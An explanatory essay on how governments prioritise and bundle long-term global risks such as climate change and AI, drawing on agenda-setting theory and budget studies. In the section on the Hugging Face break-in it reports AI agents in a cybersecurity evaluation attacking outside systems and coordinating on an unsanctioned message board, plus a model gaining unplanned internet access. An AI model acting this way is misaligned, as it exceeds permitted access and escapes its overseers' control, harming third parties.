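# How policymakers prioritise and bundle long-term global risks such as climate change and AI

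## Background: long-term global risks, government priorities and bundling

Governments have to decide how much effort to devote to dangers that could harm people across most of the world. Climate change is the best known of these, and others are pandemics, nuclear war and, in the past few years, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Officials rarely weigh these dangers against each other, because separate ministries usually deal with them under separate laws and budgets. *Global existential risks*, by the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, reduces the debate to the practical question of how governments should divide limited attention and money among threats that differ in likelihood, when some are already here and others may be far in the future.

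In research on how policymakers prioritise and bundle long-term risks, a government's agenda means the short list of problems its officials are seriously working on at a given time. The priority of a risk is the weight a government gives it, which can be measured in more than one way. Officials bundle risks when they treat several together under one name, in one office or in one decision.

### Long-term policy problems

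In *Long-Term Environmental Policy*, the political scientist Detlef Sprinz (2009) defines a long-term policy problem as one that lasts at least one human generation, involves deep uncertainty that the long time span makes worse, and has the features of a public good, both in how the problem arises and in how societies respond.

A generation here means 25 years, and the condition holds if either the harm or the remedy takes that long. Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers do not know, or do not agree on, how the system works or which numbers to put into a model of it. Sprinz's example is the price of carbon offsets, which nobody has experience predicting for a 50 percent cut in emissions over half a century. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, so each is tempted to let others pay.

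Climate change closely fits the description of a long-term global risk, as Sprinz argued in *Is Long-Term Climate Policy Feasible?*, an essay for the World Resources Institute. Replacing the fossil-fuel energy system takes decades. Nobody knows whether the world can reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050, which *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) uses as an example of deep uncertainty. Emissions also harm people other than the emitters, many of them not yet born, and a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with everyone. Sprinz estimated that an international climate strategy needs around 20 major countries, including the EU, to have an appreciable effect.

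AI is harder to classify as a long-term risk, mainly because it could cause serious harm within years. The United Nations (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 people in 136 countries, from governments, business, universities and civil society, and asked when each of 28 risks would do significant harm to a substantial part of humanity. For AI and other frontier technologies, 42% chose the next one to seven years. For inaction on climate change, 70% chose the present. The label "long-term" can therefore mislead. Climate change counts as long-term because the damage and the remedy both stretch over decades.

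By that test, only some AI harms are long-term. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a bank for a week, the harm largely ends when engineers restore the system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. That condition, by contrast, could easily outlast a generation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), an expert body that the UN General Assembly created, also warned that mistakes with AI are not always reversible. So a harm could begin within one or two terms of a parliament and then persist for generations. If so, one common explanation for the neglect of long-term problems, that politicians leave office before prevention brings benefits, applies less directly to AI.

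AI easily meets the condition of deep uncertainty, though over a much shorter horizon than Sprinz had in mind. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030. The economic forecasts they collected also differ widely. Conservative ones put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. In one large survey of experts they cite, most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI. That is a dispute about how the system works, which is what Sprinz means by deep uncertainty. The result is what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data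 may leave society exposed.

AI partly meets the public-good condition. Protection from a misused or uncontrolled AI system would benefit countries that contributed nothing to it, just as a stable climate does. But far fewer actors create the danger from AI. By the panel's figures for 2025, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15%, and private companies produced 91% of notable AI models. In principle, a handful of governments and firms could do most of the prevention, whereas climate policy needs Sprinz's twenty or so. Rivalry may well cancel that advantage. The panel warned that pure competition between companies and countries could produce a race to the bottom.

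### Global catastrophic and existential risks

A second set of terms classifies risks by how severe they could be. A global catastrophic risk is a possible event or process that could seriously harm people across most of the world. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors could probably rebuild, so it would not be existential.

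Official definitions of existential risk differ. The US Congress wrote definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk into the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title in 2022. Under that law, existential risk covers only extinction, and global catastrophic risk covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Policy Horizons Canada's definition of existential risk includes anything that could permanently limit humanity's development. The difference matters for AI. If people survived but permanently lost the ability to direct their own affairs, the Canadian definition would plausibly count that outcome as existential, but the American one would not.

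Climate change fits awkwardly into both. The American lawmakers listed "sudden and severe changes to the climate" as an example of a catastrophic threat, alongside pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. Their examples do not include gradual warming, the focus of most climate policy. Policy Horizons Canada notes that some lists of existential risks added runaway climate change only recently, and that not everyone considers current warming an existential risk.

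Catastrophic and existential risks overlap only partly with what Sprinz calls long-term problems. His long-term problems include soil degradation and declining fisheries, which few people would call existential, while an asteroid could cause a catastrophe in a day.

### When climate change and AI reached governments

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate but, as Sprinz and Tørstad point out, they did not specify how or by when. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set long-term global goals, including balancing emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of this century, and encouraged each country to draw up a long-term strategy. Many countries have since adopted net-zero targets and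 climate framework laws.

International cooperation on AI has moved faster than it did on climate change. World leaders discussed AI's risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, and further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in 2026. In August 2025, according to an account from Fudan University, the UN General Assembly established a standing scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first dialogue met in Geneva, and expects a comprehensive report in 2027. The panel was established less than two years after the first AI summit, while the Paris Agreement came 23 years after the climate convention. However, founding an advisory panel is much easier to agree on than cutting emissions.

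### Three measures of priority

In a hypothetical government, the finance ministry has 300 million in new money and receives three bids for it. The climate unit wants 400 million for flood defences, the pandemic unit wants 120 million for disease surveillance, and the AI unit wants 40 million to hire engineers who can test new models. The prime minister has focused on AI in speeches this year. The national risk register, an official list of dangers that civil servants score by likelihood and impact, has a pandemic at the top. The climate unit already has the largest budget. Each risk is therefore the government's top priority by a different measure.

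The speeches show attention, the time and words that officials devote to a problem. In *Comparing Government Agendas*, Mortensen, Green-Pedersen and colleagues studied attention using the speeches that almost all European governments give at the start of a parliamentary session to set out their plans. The register shows stated ranking, the order in which people place risks when they have to compare them. The budget shows resources, which also include staff and legal powers.

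The UN survey is an example of stated ranking. Respondents judged the likelihood and severity of each risk, and the UN combined the two into an importance score. Climate inaction came first of the 28 risks with 37.2, and AI and frontier technologies came seventeenth with 31.0. Scores ranged only from 23.4 to 37.2, so fairly small differences put AI in the middle of the list. AI's rank also varied by region, reaching the top ten in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia. Governments had already held AI summits at Bletchley and, in May of the survey year, in Seoul, which suggests that leaders paid more attention to AI than would be expected from its rank. That comparison is rough because many respondents did not work in government.

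Respondents also rated how well international institutions were prepared for each risk. Climate inaction scored 4.8, the highest of any risk, against 4.1 for AI. Most of the gap came from scores for identifying the risk (5.5 against 4.2), while scores for mitigating it were close (4.4 against 4.1). In the respondents' view, decades of official attention to climate change had done more to help institutions understand the problem than to help them deal with it.

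Governments' speeches and budgets reflect different priorities partly because budgets are harder to change. In *Representation, Agendas and Institutions* (2012), Bevan and Jennings compared what the American and British publics named as the most important problem with what their governments did between 1951 and 2003. Executive speeches responded most to public concern, and laws and budgets responded less. They attribute the difference largely to friction, or institutional resistance to change. A leader can quickly add a paragraph to a speech, whereas a law needs a majority and much of a budget is already committed. *Dynamic Agenda Representation in Comparative Perspective* (2013), also by Bevan and Jennings, extended the comparison to six countries and again found speeches more responsive than legislation. Both studies covered policy in general, so they give a reason to expect the same gap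 for catastrophic risks but did not measure it for those risks.

What a government spends on a risk depends on the cost of the remedy as well as on how much the risk matters to it. Flood defences cost much more than a team of AI testers, so the imaginary ministry could fund the AI bid in full, turn down most of the climate bid, and still spend more on climate. A government can also act through law at little cost to itself, for instance by requiring companies to test their own models. A small budget is therefore weak evidence of low priority unless the remedy costs a lot of public money.

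### Three levels of bundling

The loosest form of bundling is a shared label. Suppose the government publishes a strategy that describes floods, pandemics and AI failures as global catastrophic risks. The funding bids for these risks may still go to three different spending teams in the finance ministry, each of which compares its bid with what the bidding unit received last year. Ministers would talk about the risks differently, but the allocation of money could stay the same.

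A shared office or process goes further, with a single secretariat that collects the bids and asks every unit how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, and what the money would change. The political scientists Trein and Cejudo describe a more ambitious version, called policy integration, in which agencies from different fields coordinate their work and combine their policy instruments on a problem that no single agency can solve. The secretariat might notice, for example, that the AI unit and the pandemic unit both want to stop novices from using AI to develop a biological weapon. (Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.) The two units could then run one joint project. But if the secretariat then returns the bids to separate spending teams,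 nobody has yet had to choose between spending on floods and spending on AI.

That choice arises only when the decision is shared. One committee now holds the 300 million and must divide it among bids totalling 560 million. If it pays for the AI and pandemic bids in full, 140 million remains for flood defences. The committee has to compare a harm that might arrive in three years with one that will build up over fifty, and any of the units may receive less than its own spending team would have given it. A shared decision can also be a package, such as a single bill containing all three programmes, which legislators must accept or reject as a whole.

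A government can adopt one level without the others. The American law of 2022 supplies a shared label and a shared process, since it directs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the administrator of the federal emergency agency to coordinate one assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from more than a dozen other departments and agencies. Its instructions for that assessment do not include a common budget. Conversely, programmes in any ordinary budget round share a budget in a weak sense. They all draw on the same taxes, so more for one leaves less for the rest, even if no official ever compares the climate bid with the AI bid.

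## How an issue gets onto a government's agenda

Specialists do most of a government's day-to-day work on climate change, AI and other issues. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call each community of specialists a policy subsystem. Thousands of issues can move forward at once in these subsystems, but a president or legislature takes up only one or a few at a time. In interviews with researchers, policymakers often cite lack of time.

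This bottleneck limits how much a policy can change. Members of a subsystem bargain and adjust policy in small steps. Large changes usually come after an issue reaches national leaders, because people who had no part in the old arrangements then join the argument. In the imaginary government with 300 million to spend, the climate unit could redraw its flood maps every year without involving the prime minister, but it could not get 400 million for flood defences that way. Even when a reform reaches the leaders, they often drop or weaken it before deciding on it.

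Three theories of how issues get onto a government's agenda dominate the research. Anthony Downs described how public attention rises and falls, John Kingdon explained why attention only sometimes leads to action, and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy tends to change in jumps.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that American attention to a domestic problem depends more on a regular cycle of interest and boredom than on changes in the problem. At the time, public concern about the environment had grown much faster than the environment had deteriorated.

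The cycle begins with a pre-problem stage, in which conditions are already bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Then people discover the problem, often after dramatic events, and become both alarmed and eager to solve it quickly. Gradually they realise how much a solution would cost, and that the source of the problem also benefits many of them. Cars, for example, cause smog and congestion but give millions of people mobility. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and usually a newer problem is already competing for their attention. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of interest, but most of the agencies and programmes the government created at the peak survive.

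Downs expected public interest in a problem to surge and then fade if the problem harms a minority of people, arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and is not exciting in itself. Climate change fits this description fairly well, because in any given year it seriously harms a minority of people in rich countries, nearly everyone there has benefited from fossil fuels, and a slow rise in temperature is hard to make exciting. AI also benefits many of the people it might endanger, but companies release new models every few months, so the public may take longer to lose interest.

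Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea, which he had not measured himself, on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For the environment, they found no changes before the 1960s and two-thirds of them in the 1970s. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim that a surge of attention has lasting effects. The data end too early to show whether the same happened with the environment, his own example. Reorganising an agency is also only a rough sign of a change in policy, as Peters and Hogwood acknowledge.

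### Kingdon's three streams

Downs's cycle does not explain why only some surges of attention lead to laws. Kingdon, an American political scientist, took up that question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He built on the "garbage can" model of organisations. In this model, problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains. For example, an official may favour a carbon tax for years before finding a problem that ministers want to solve with it, such as a budget deficit.

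Kingdon described three streams of activity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. Officials may notice a problem because a statistic worsens, an existing programme fails, or a sudden, visible event (a "focusing event") draws their attention to it. The policy stream contains the ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government develop. The political stream contains conditions such as the national mood and the party in power.

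A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the problem, policy and politics streams. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon called the people who join the streams policy entrepreneurs because they invest time, energy and resources in a proposal. They show that their preferred solution fits a problem leaders currently care about. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that the solution may have to exist before the problem gets attention, because attention often moves on before anyone can design one.

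Not every disaster creates an opportunity for new policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared activity in the US Congress before and after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes prompted more discussion of new policy than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had already organised to press for better preparation.

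### Climate change in 1988

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought in the United States, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming trend was not natural variation. Hansen and others had testified about the greenhouse effect in earlier years but attracted much less notice.

Proposals already existed in the policy stream. UN bodies had been planning an intergovernmental scientific panel since 1987, and a conference in Toronto in June 1988 called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The political stream also looked favourable, as George H. W. Bush, campaigning for president that year, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". Senator Tim Wirth, who had helped to arrange Hansen's hearing, acted as a policy entrepreneur and introduced a bill to reduce American emissions.

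The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first met that November. Wirth's bill did not become law, and Bush's administration successfully resisted binding targets in negotiations for the 1992 UN climate convention. In Kingdon's terms, the panel was a cheap proposal that was nearly ready when the issue gained attention. Emission cuts would have imposed costs on powerful industries, and political support for them was much weaker than the campaign promise suggested.

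The heat and the hearing cannot have prompted the plan for a panel, because UN bodies were already working on it a year earlier. Both events may have made governments keener to take part, but the dates alone are not enough to show that.

### AI from late 2022 to mid-2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch worked much like a focusing event such as a disaster, because anyone in government could try the technology and see what it could do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Researchers and company executives signed it.

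In Sweden, academics led the public argument about AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, published between 2000 and October 2023. Three of the researchers divided up the pieces and classified them by hand. Academics wrote 31 and politicians wrote 14. Eleven pieces were mainly about long-term risk, which the paper uses to mean hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. No politician or academic computer scientist wrote any of these, and one mathematician wrote four. Articles about immediate risks, such as biased facial recognition, increased most after ChatGPT's release. The sample is small and covers only opinion pages, but it suggests that a few experts put the most extreme risks into the problem stream while Swedish politicians mostly stayed out of that debate.

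The European Union already had a policy solution, the AI Act, when ChatGPT was released. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, more than a year and a half earlier, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024. ChatGPT's release therefore cannot explain why the EU had a bill, but it helps explain why lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

The United States had no comparable bill close to passing. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. An order needs only the president's signature, so it suited a short window, but a later president could revoke it just as easily, and President Trump did so in January 2025. AI had become more capable in the meantime, but the political stream had changed.

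### The Hugging Face break-in and what followed

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The incident provided a real case to support warnings about AI systems acting outside human control.

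Trump's public position did not move steadily towards caution afterwards. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity ("Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...", Associated Press, September 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence ("Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...", Washington Examiner, October 2026). By early November he said he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China ("Trump says AI risks can be managed...", Reuters, November 2026). Yet on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" ("Trump warns against robust regulations...", Bloomberg, November 2026).

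The break-in may have prompted the task force, but the announcement came more than two months later, and other events in between could also have prompted it. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) described four cases in which the company's own models had broken into real outside systems during tests. On 20 September, according to OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Rivalry with China is another possible cause. Documents showing when staff first proposed the task force, or interviews with the people who drafted the proposal, would be much better evidence than the order of events.

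California's response is more clearly linked to the break-in, because its lawsuit is about the attack and would not have been brought without it. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards".

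In Britain the link is even weaker. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter, December 2026). So the problem had the prime minister's attention and a proposal was available, but the government was not yet ready to adopt it.

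Federal spending on crime and justice in the United States doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime had all risen shortly before, and each probably reinforced the others. Even with decades of data, Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which was the primary cause.

### Can the streams model be wrong?

Kingdon's model fits the climate and AI episodes easily, and critics regard that ease as its main weakness. After the fact, an analyst can explain a government's action by saying that the streams came together, or its inaction by finding a stream that was not ready. The model therefore does not predict whether a government will act.

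The way researchers use the model has made this worse. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and report a long-standing complaint that such work lacks rigour and does not define or measure the key concepts consistently. For example, two researchers can write about the national mood and mean different things by it.

Defenders of the multiple streams model have replied to critics by proposing testable hypotheses. The core hypothesis in *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, by Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, is that agenda change becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready to be joined, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. An article by Herweg and colleagues adapts the model to parliamentary systems, where party leaders largely control the political stream, and derives testable hypotheses for these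 systems.

The core hypothesis is only that certain conditions make agenda change more likely, so a single case cannot refute it. Researchers need many cases, including those in which all the conditions held but the agenda did not change, and they have to judge whether each stream was ready without looking at the outcome. *Of Barriers to Entry for Medium and Large n Multiple Streams Applications*, which Herweg co-wrote, discusses how to measure Kingdon's mostly figurative concepts and whether to use regression or other comparative methods. It concludes that the barriers to such large studies are high but not insurmountable.

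Parts of the model are easier to test quantitatively. Birkland's counts of congressional activity, for example, could have shown that disasters have no effect on the agenda. Another test concerns the common idea that elections open windows. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) cites work by John and Jennings on the annual speech in which British governments announce their plans. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in a new government's first year. Elections may well open some windows, but most large shifts in attention, at least in Britain, must have another source.

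Kingdon's model also gives a forecast for AI. In December 2026 President Trump was paying attention to the problem but opposed robust regulation, so the model implies that a strict federal law is unlikely until the political stream changes. If Congress passed such a law and Trump signed it without any visible change in the national mood, party control or his stated position, that would count against the model.

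### Baumgartner and Jones's punctuated equilibrium

Kingdon mainly studied when an issue gets attention. From the early 1990s onwards, Baumgartner and Jones studied how much policy changes as a result. They found that most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium.

*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) begins its explanation with friction, the resistance to change that makes budgets slower to respond than speeches. Friction includes leaders' limited attention as well as formal obstacles such as vetoes. The paper expresses the simplest case as R = βS − C, where R is the change in policy, S is the signal that reaches the government, β is the benefit of responding to it, and C is the cost of acting. Policy would change in proportion to the signal if acting had no cost,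 but because it does, the government does nothing until the benefit of acting, βS, exceeds C.

Pressure that a government ignores can build up. Suppose a problem gets worse by two units a year and ministers act only once the backlog reaches ten. They will do nothing for four years, then make five years' worth of changes in the fifth. An observer who saw only the fifth year might think something dramatic had happened, although the problem had worsened at the same rate throughout. Jones and colleagues compare the process to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates together until the accumulated pressure suddenly moves them.

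Social Security, the American public pension system, followed this pattern. Between major reforms in 1939 and 1950, Congress made only two very minor adjustments, although presidents urged expansion and members introduced many bills. In 1950 it raised benefits by 77% and extended coverage to many more workers. Real spending grew by 3% in the fiscal year before the change, 25% in the next and 37% in the one after that.

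People who benefit from existing policy make it harder to change. When a single interest dominates policymaking on an issue, Baumgartner and colleagues call it a policy monopoly, and a simple, attractive image of the policy usually supports it. American nuclear power policy was stable while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage. New participants then felt entitled to intervene, and each intervention attracted others. AI policy could plausibly change in the same way if the public came to associate the technology more with computer break-ins than with economic growth.

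### The evidence from budgets

Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts how yearly changes in government spending should be distributed. If governments responded in proportion to problems, these changes should roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, because thousands of mostly unrelated problems get better or worse each year and their combined changes should be approximately normal. If friction matters, many programmes should hardly change, a few should change enormously, and moderate changes should be scarce, giving the distribution a tall centre and fat tails.

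Researchers summarise this shape with a statistic called kurtosis. To calculate it, they average the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, then divide by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives great weight to extreme values. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, however wide it is. If 98 of 100 programmes keep the same budget, one grows by 10% and one shrinks by 10%, the kurtosis of the changes is 50. If half the programmes grow by 10% and half shrink by 10%, it is 1, even though far more money has moved.

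Jones and colleagues calculated it for American institutions. The two budget series averaged 72, policy processes such as hearings and statutes averaged 23, and inputs such as elections, news coverage and the stock market averaged 6. Friction would produce this order, because changing the subject of a newspaper story is easier than holding a hearing, which is easier than rewriting a budget.

However, one extreme value can distort ordinary kurtosis, so the 2009 comparison of the United States, Denmark and Belgium by Baumgartner and colleagues also used L-kurtosis, which extreme values affect less. A normal curve has an L-kurtosis of about 0.123, and the published values for 31 of the 32 series are clearly higher. The exception is Danish radio news, listed as .025. This may be a misprint for 0.25, since the series has an ordinary kurtosis of 18.

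| L-kurtosis of yearly or election-to-election changes | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Laws or bills | 0.25 (statutes) | 0.26 (bills and government reports) | 0.29 (laws) |
| Budgets | 0.48 (spending authority by programme) | 0.49 (appropriations) | 0.64 |

Budgets stand out in all three countries, and *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* extended this finding to many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential. The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker, because American statutes have about the same L-kurtosis as presidential elections and a lower one than House elections.

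The fat tails could have an explanation other than friction. Desmarais showed in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* that they are evidence of friction only if the problems and demands reaching the government are themselves normally distributed, which requires their variance to stay constant over time. If calm years alternate with turbulent ones, pooling them produces a tall centre and fat tails even when the government responds in exact proportion. Desmarais found these changes in variance in a major series of public opinion data. Baumgartner and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem, arguing that elections, laws and budgets in one country all respond to the same underlying conditions, so differences between them must come from the institutions. Their argument supports the claim that budgets involve more friction than other decisions, but it does not show how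 much friction contributes to the fat tails.

### What the theories predict before a disaster

By December 2026, AI had caused incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but no global catastrophe. Anyone who wants governments to prevent one needs to know whether governments will act before it happens.

Downs's account gives little reason to expect that long-term risks will gain and hold public attention. A risk that mainly worries experts stays in the pre-problem stage. He allowed that the public may discover a problem without a dramatic event, but said little about how. If people did start paying attention and no visible harm followed, they would probably lose interest once they learned how much prevention would cost.

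In Kingdon's model, a disaster is only one way to open a policy window. No single climate disaster led to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, for example. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had campaigned for a bill since 2005. The Conservative opposition under David Cameron endorsed the idea while courting green voters, and the Labour government then adopted it. For AI, the model implies that advocates should have detailed proposals ready and look for openings in party competition as well as in accidents.

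Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts a long period of too little action followed by a sudden, possibly excessive response, but it doesn't predict when that response will come. Baumgartner and colleagues add that the threshold for action depends on what else is on the agenda. Issues related to the "war on terror" got attention more easily in the United States after 2001, while a war or an economic crisis makes it harder for unrelated issues to get attention. Bundling could help a neglected risk by linking it to an issue that already has attention. A government already worried about cyberattacks might take up AI agents as part of the same problem, though it would probably concentrate on hacking and pay less attention to other dangers from AI.

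None of these theories explains much about how officials judge a danger whose likelihood nobody knows. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) adds such judgements to Kingdon's model. Officials who face deep uncertainty may fall back on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle, which favours preventive action before the evidence of harm is conclusive. Which rule they use may depend on their values, their country's culture and the situation. Two governments could therefore read the same report on AI and reach opposite decisions.

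Governments can take some action on a risk without a disaster to prompt them. In 2023, Britain held the Bletchley summit and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, when the most prominent recent event was a chatbot's success. But these measures cost little and required almost no sacrifice from voters or companies, so they are weak evidence that a government would spend heavily or impose large sacrifices to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe.

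## Why distant harms lose to near ones

Serious prevention imposes costs on today's voters and companies for a benefit that arrives later, if at all. Different researchers have blamed impatient voters, cautious politicians, the way economists value the future, governments' inability to bind their successors, and the groups that would have to pay. Some of these explanations fit AI much less well than they fit climate change.

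### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence that voters are short-sighted comes from US disaster spending. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared votes in more than 3,000 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided federal disaster spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed in a county when either kind of spending rose, accounting for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

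Healy and Malhotra estimated that an increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person over three years gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The relief estimate needs some caution because presidents also sent more relief to counties that had supported them before. Healy and Malhotra controlled for earlier votes but could not assign the money at random.

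Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. They estimate that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, or $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next four-year election cycle, or $7.37 per dollar spent. The total return rises to about $15 per dollar when they include later cycles and allow for 4% interest and the projects' gradual wear. These are averages for projects the government chose to fund, so additional projects might return less. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

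Despite the paper's title, Healy and Malhotra's tests give little support to shortsightedness as the reason. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term. Who received the money mattered more, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. A sea wall and a team of AI testers both protect many people without paying them directly, so on this evidence neither would win many votes even if its benefits arrived before the next election.

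Other researchers doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% said prevention should come before relief and 20% said the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents then rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

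Both sets of results could be right, because voters may want prevention without knowing which politicians provided it. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had done, whereas real voters see relief on the news after a hurricane and rarely hear about a levee that held.

Survey respondents also don't have to pay for the policies they support, so Gilens and colleagues looked at referendums. Voters approved nine of 11 state measures devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022 (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, and campaigners may have waited for a favourable moment, such as the aftermath of a flood. But these results make it hard to argue that voters refuse to pay for prevention.

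With AI, voters would probably find it even harder to see what a government had prevented. People can look at a levee, but few would notice a test that stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. People also value delayed policy benefits less, largely because they are unsure about the long term, as Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found in an experiment reported in *Why do citizens discount the future*. Much of that doubt would disappear if the benefit of a pension reform came in five years instead of fifty, but a shorter wait would still leave much of it with AI, because experts disagree even about the next few years.

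Düvel and Schmidt (2026) point out in *The obligation to long-term governance* that lawmakers typically represent people who can vote now, while many victims of long-term problems cannot. AI avoids this electoral obstacle because most of the people an AI disaster in the early 2030s would harm are alive today, and many of them vote.

### Are politicians unusually impatient?

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2017) gave decision tasks to elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of citizens. One task measured how large a future return had to be before someone would wait two years for it. The average was 14.31 for politicians and 14.63 for citizens (*Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*), a difference that could easily be chance. Mentioning an election did not significantly change the politicians'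 answers. The averages give no sign that politicians are more impatient than citizens, although the paper's abstract calls politicians' time preferences "distinct".

The politicians differed more from citizens in their attachment to past decisions. In one scenario, a $500 million government loan programme had returned less than officials had projected, and the officials wanted another $100 million to recover the rest. Some 84% of politicians voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Politicians also stuck more closely to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. These habits would tend to protect established climate programmes and fossil-fuel subsidies, but not a new AI programme, which has no past spending behind it.

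*Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, 2023) gave more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada a more realistic choice, asking them to imagine a major bridge in very poor repair. Quick repairs would keep it open for another ten years. A new bridge would last at least 60 years but take five to build and disrupt traffic throughout. In 2021 and 2022 the researchers described the disruption as much worse than they had in 2020, to see whether politicians would change their minds.

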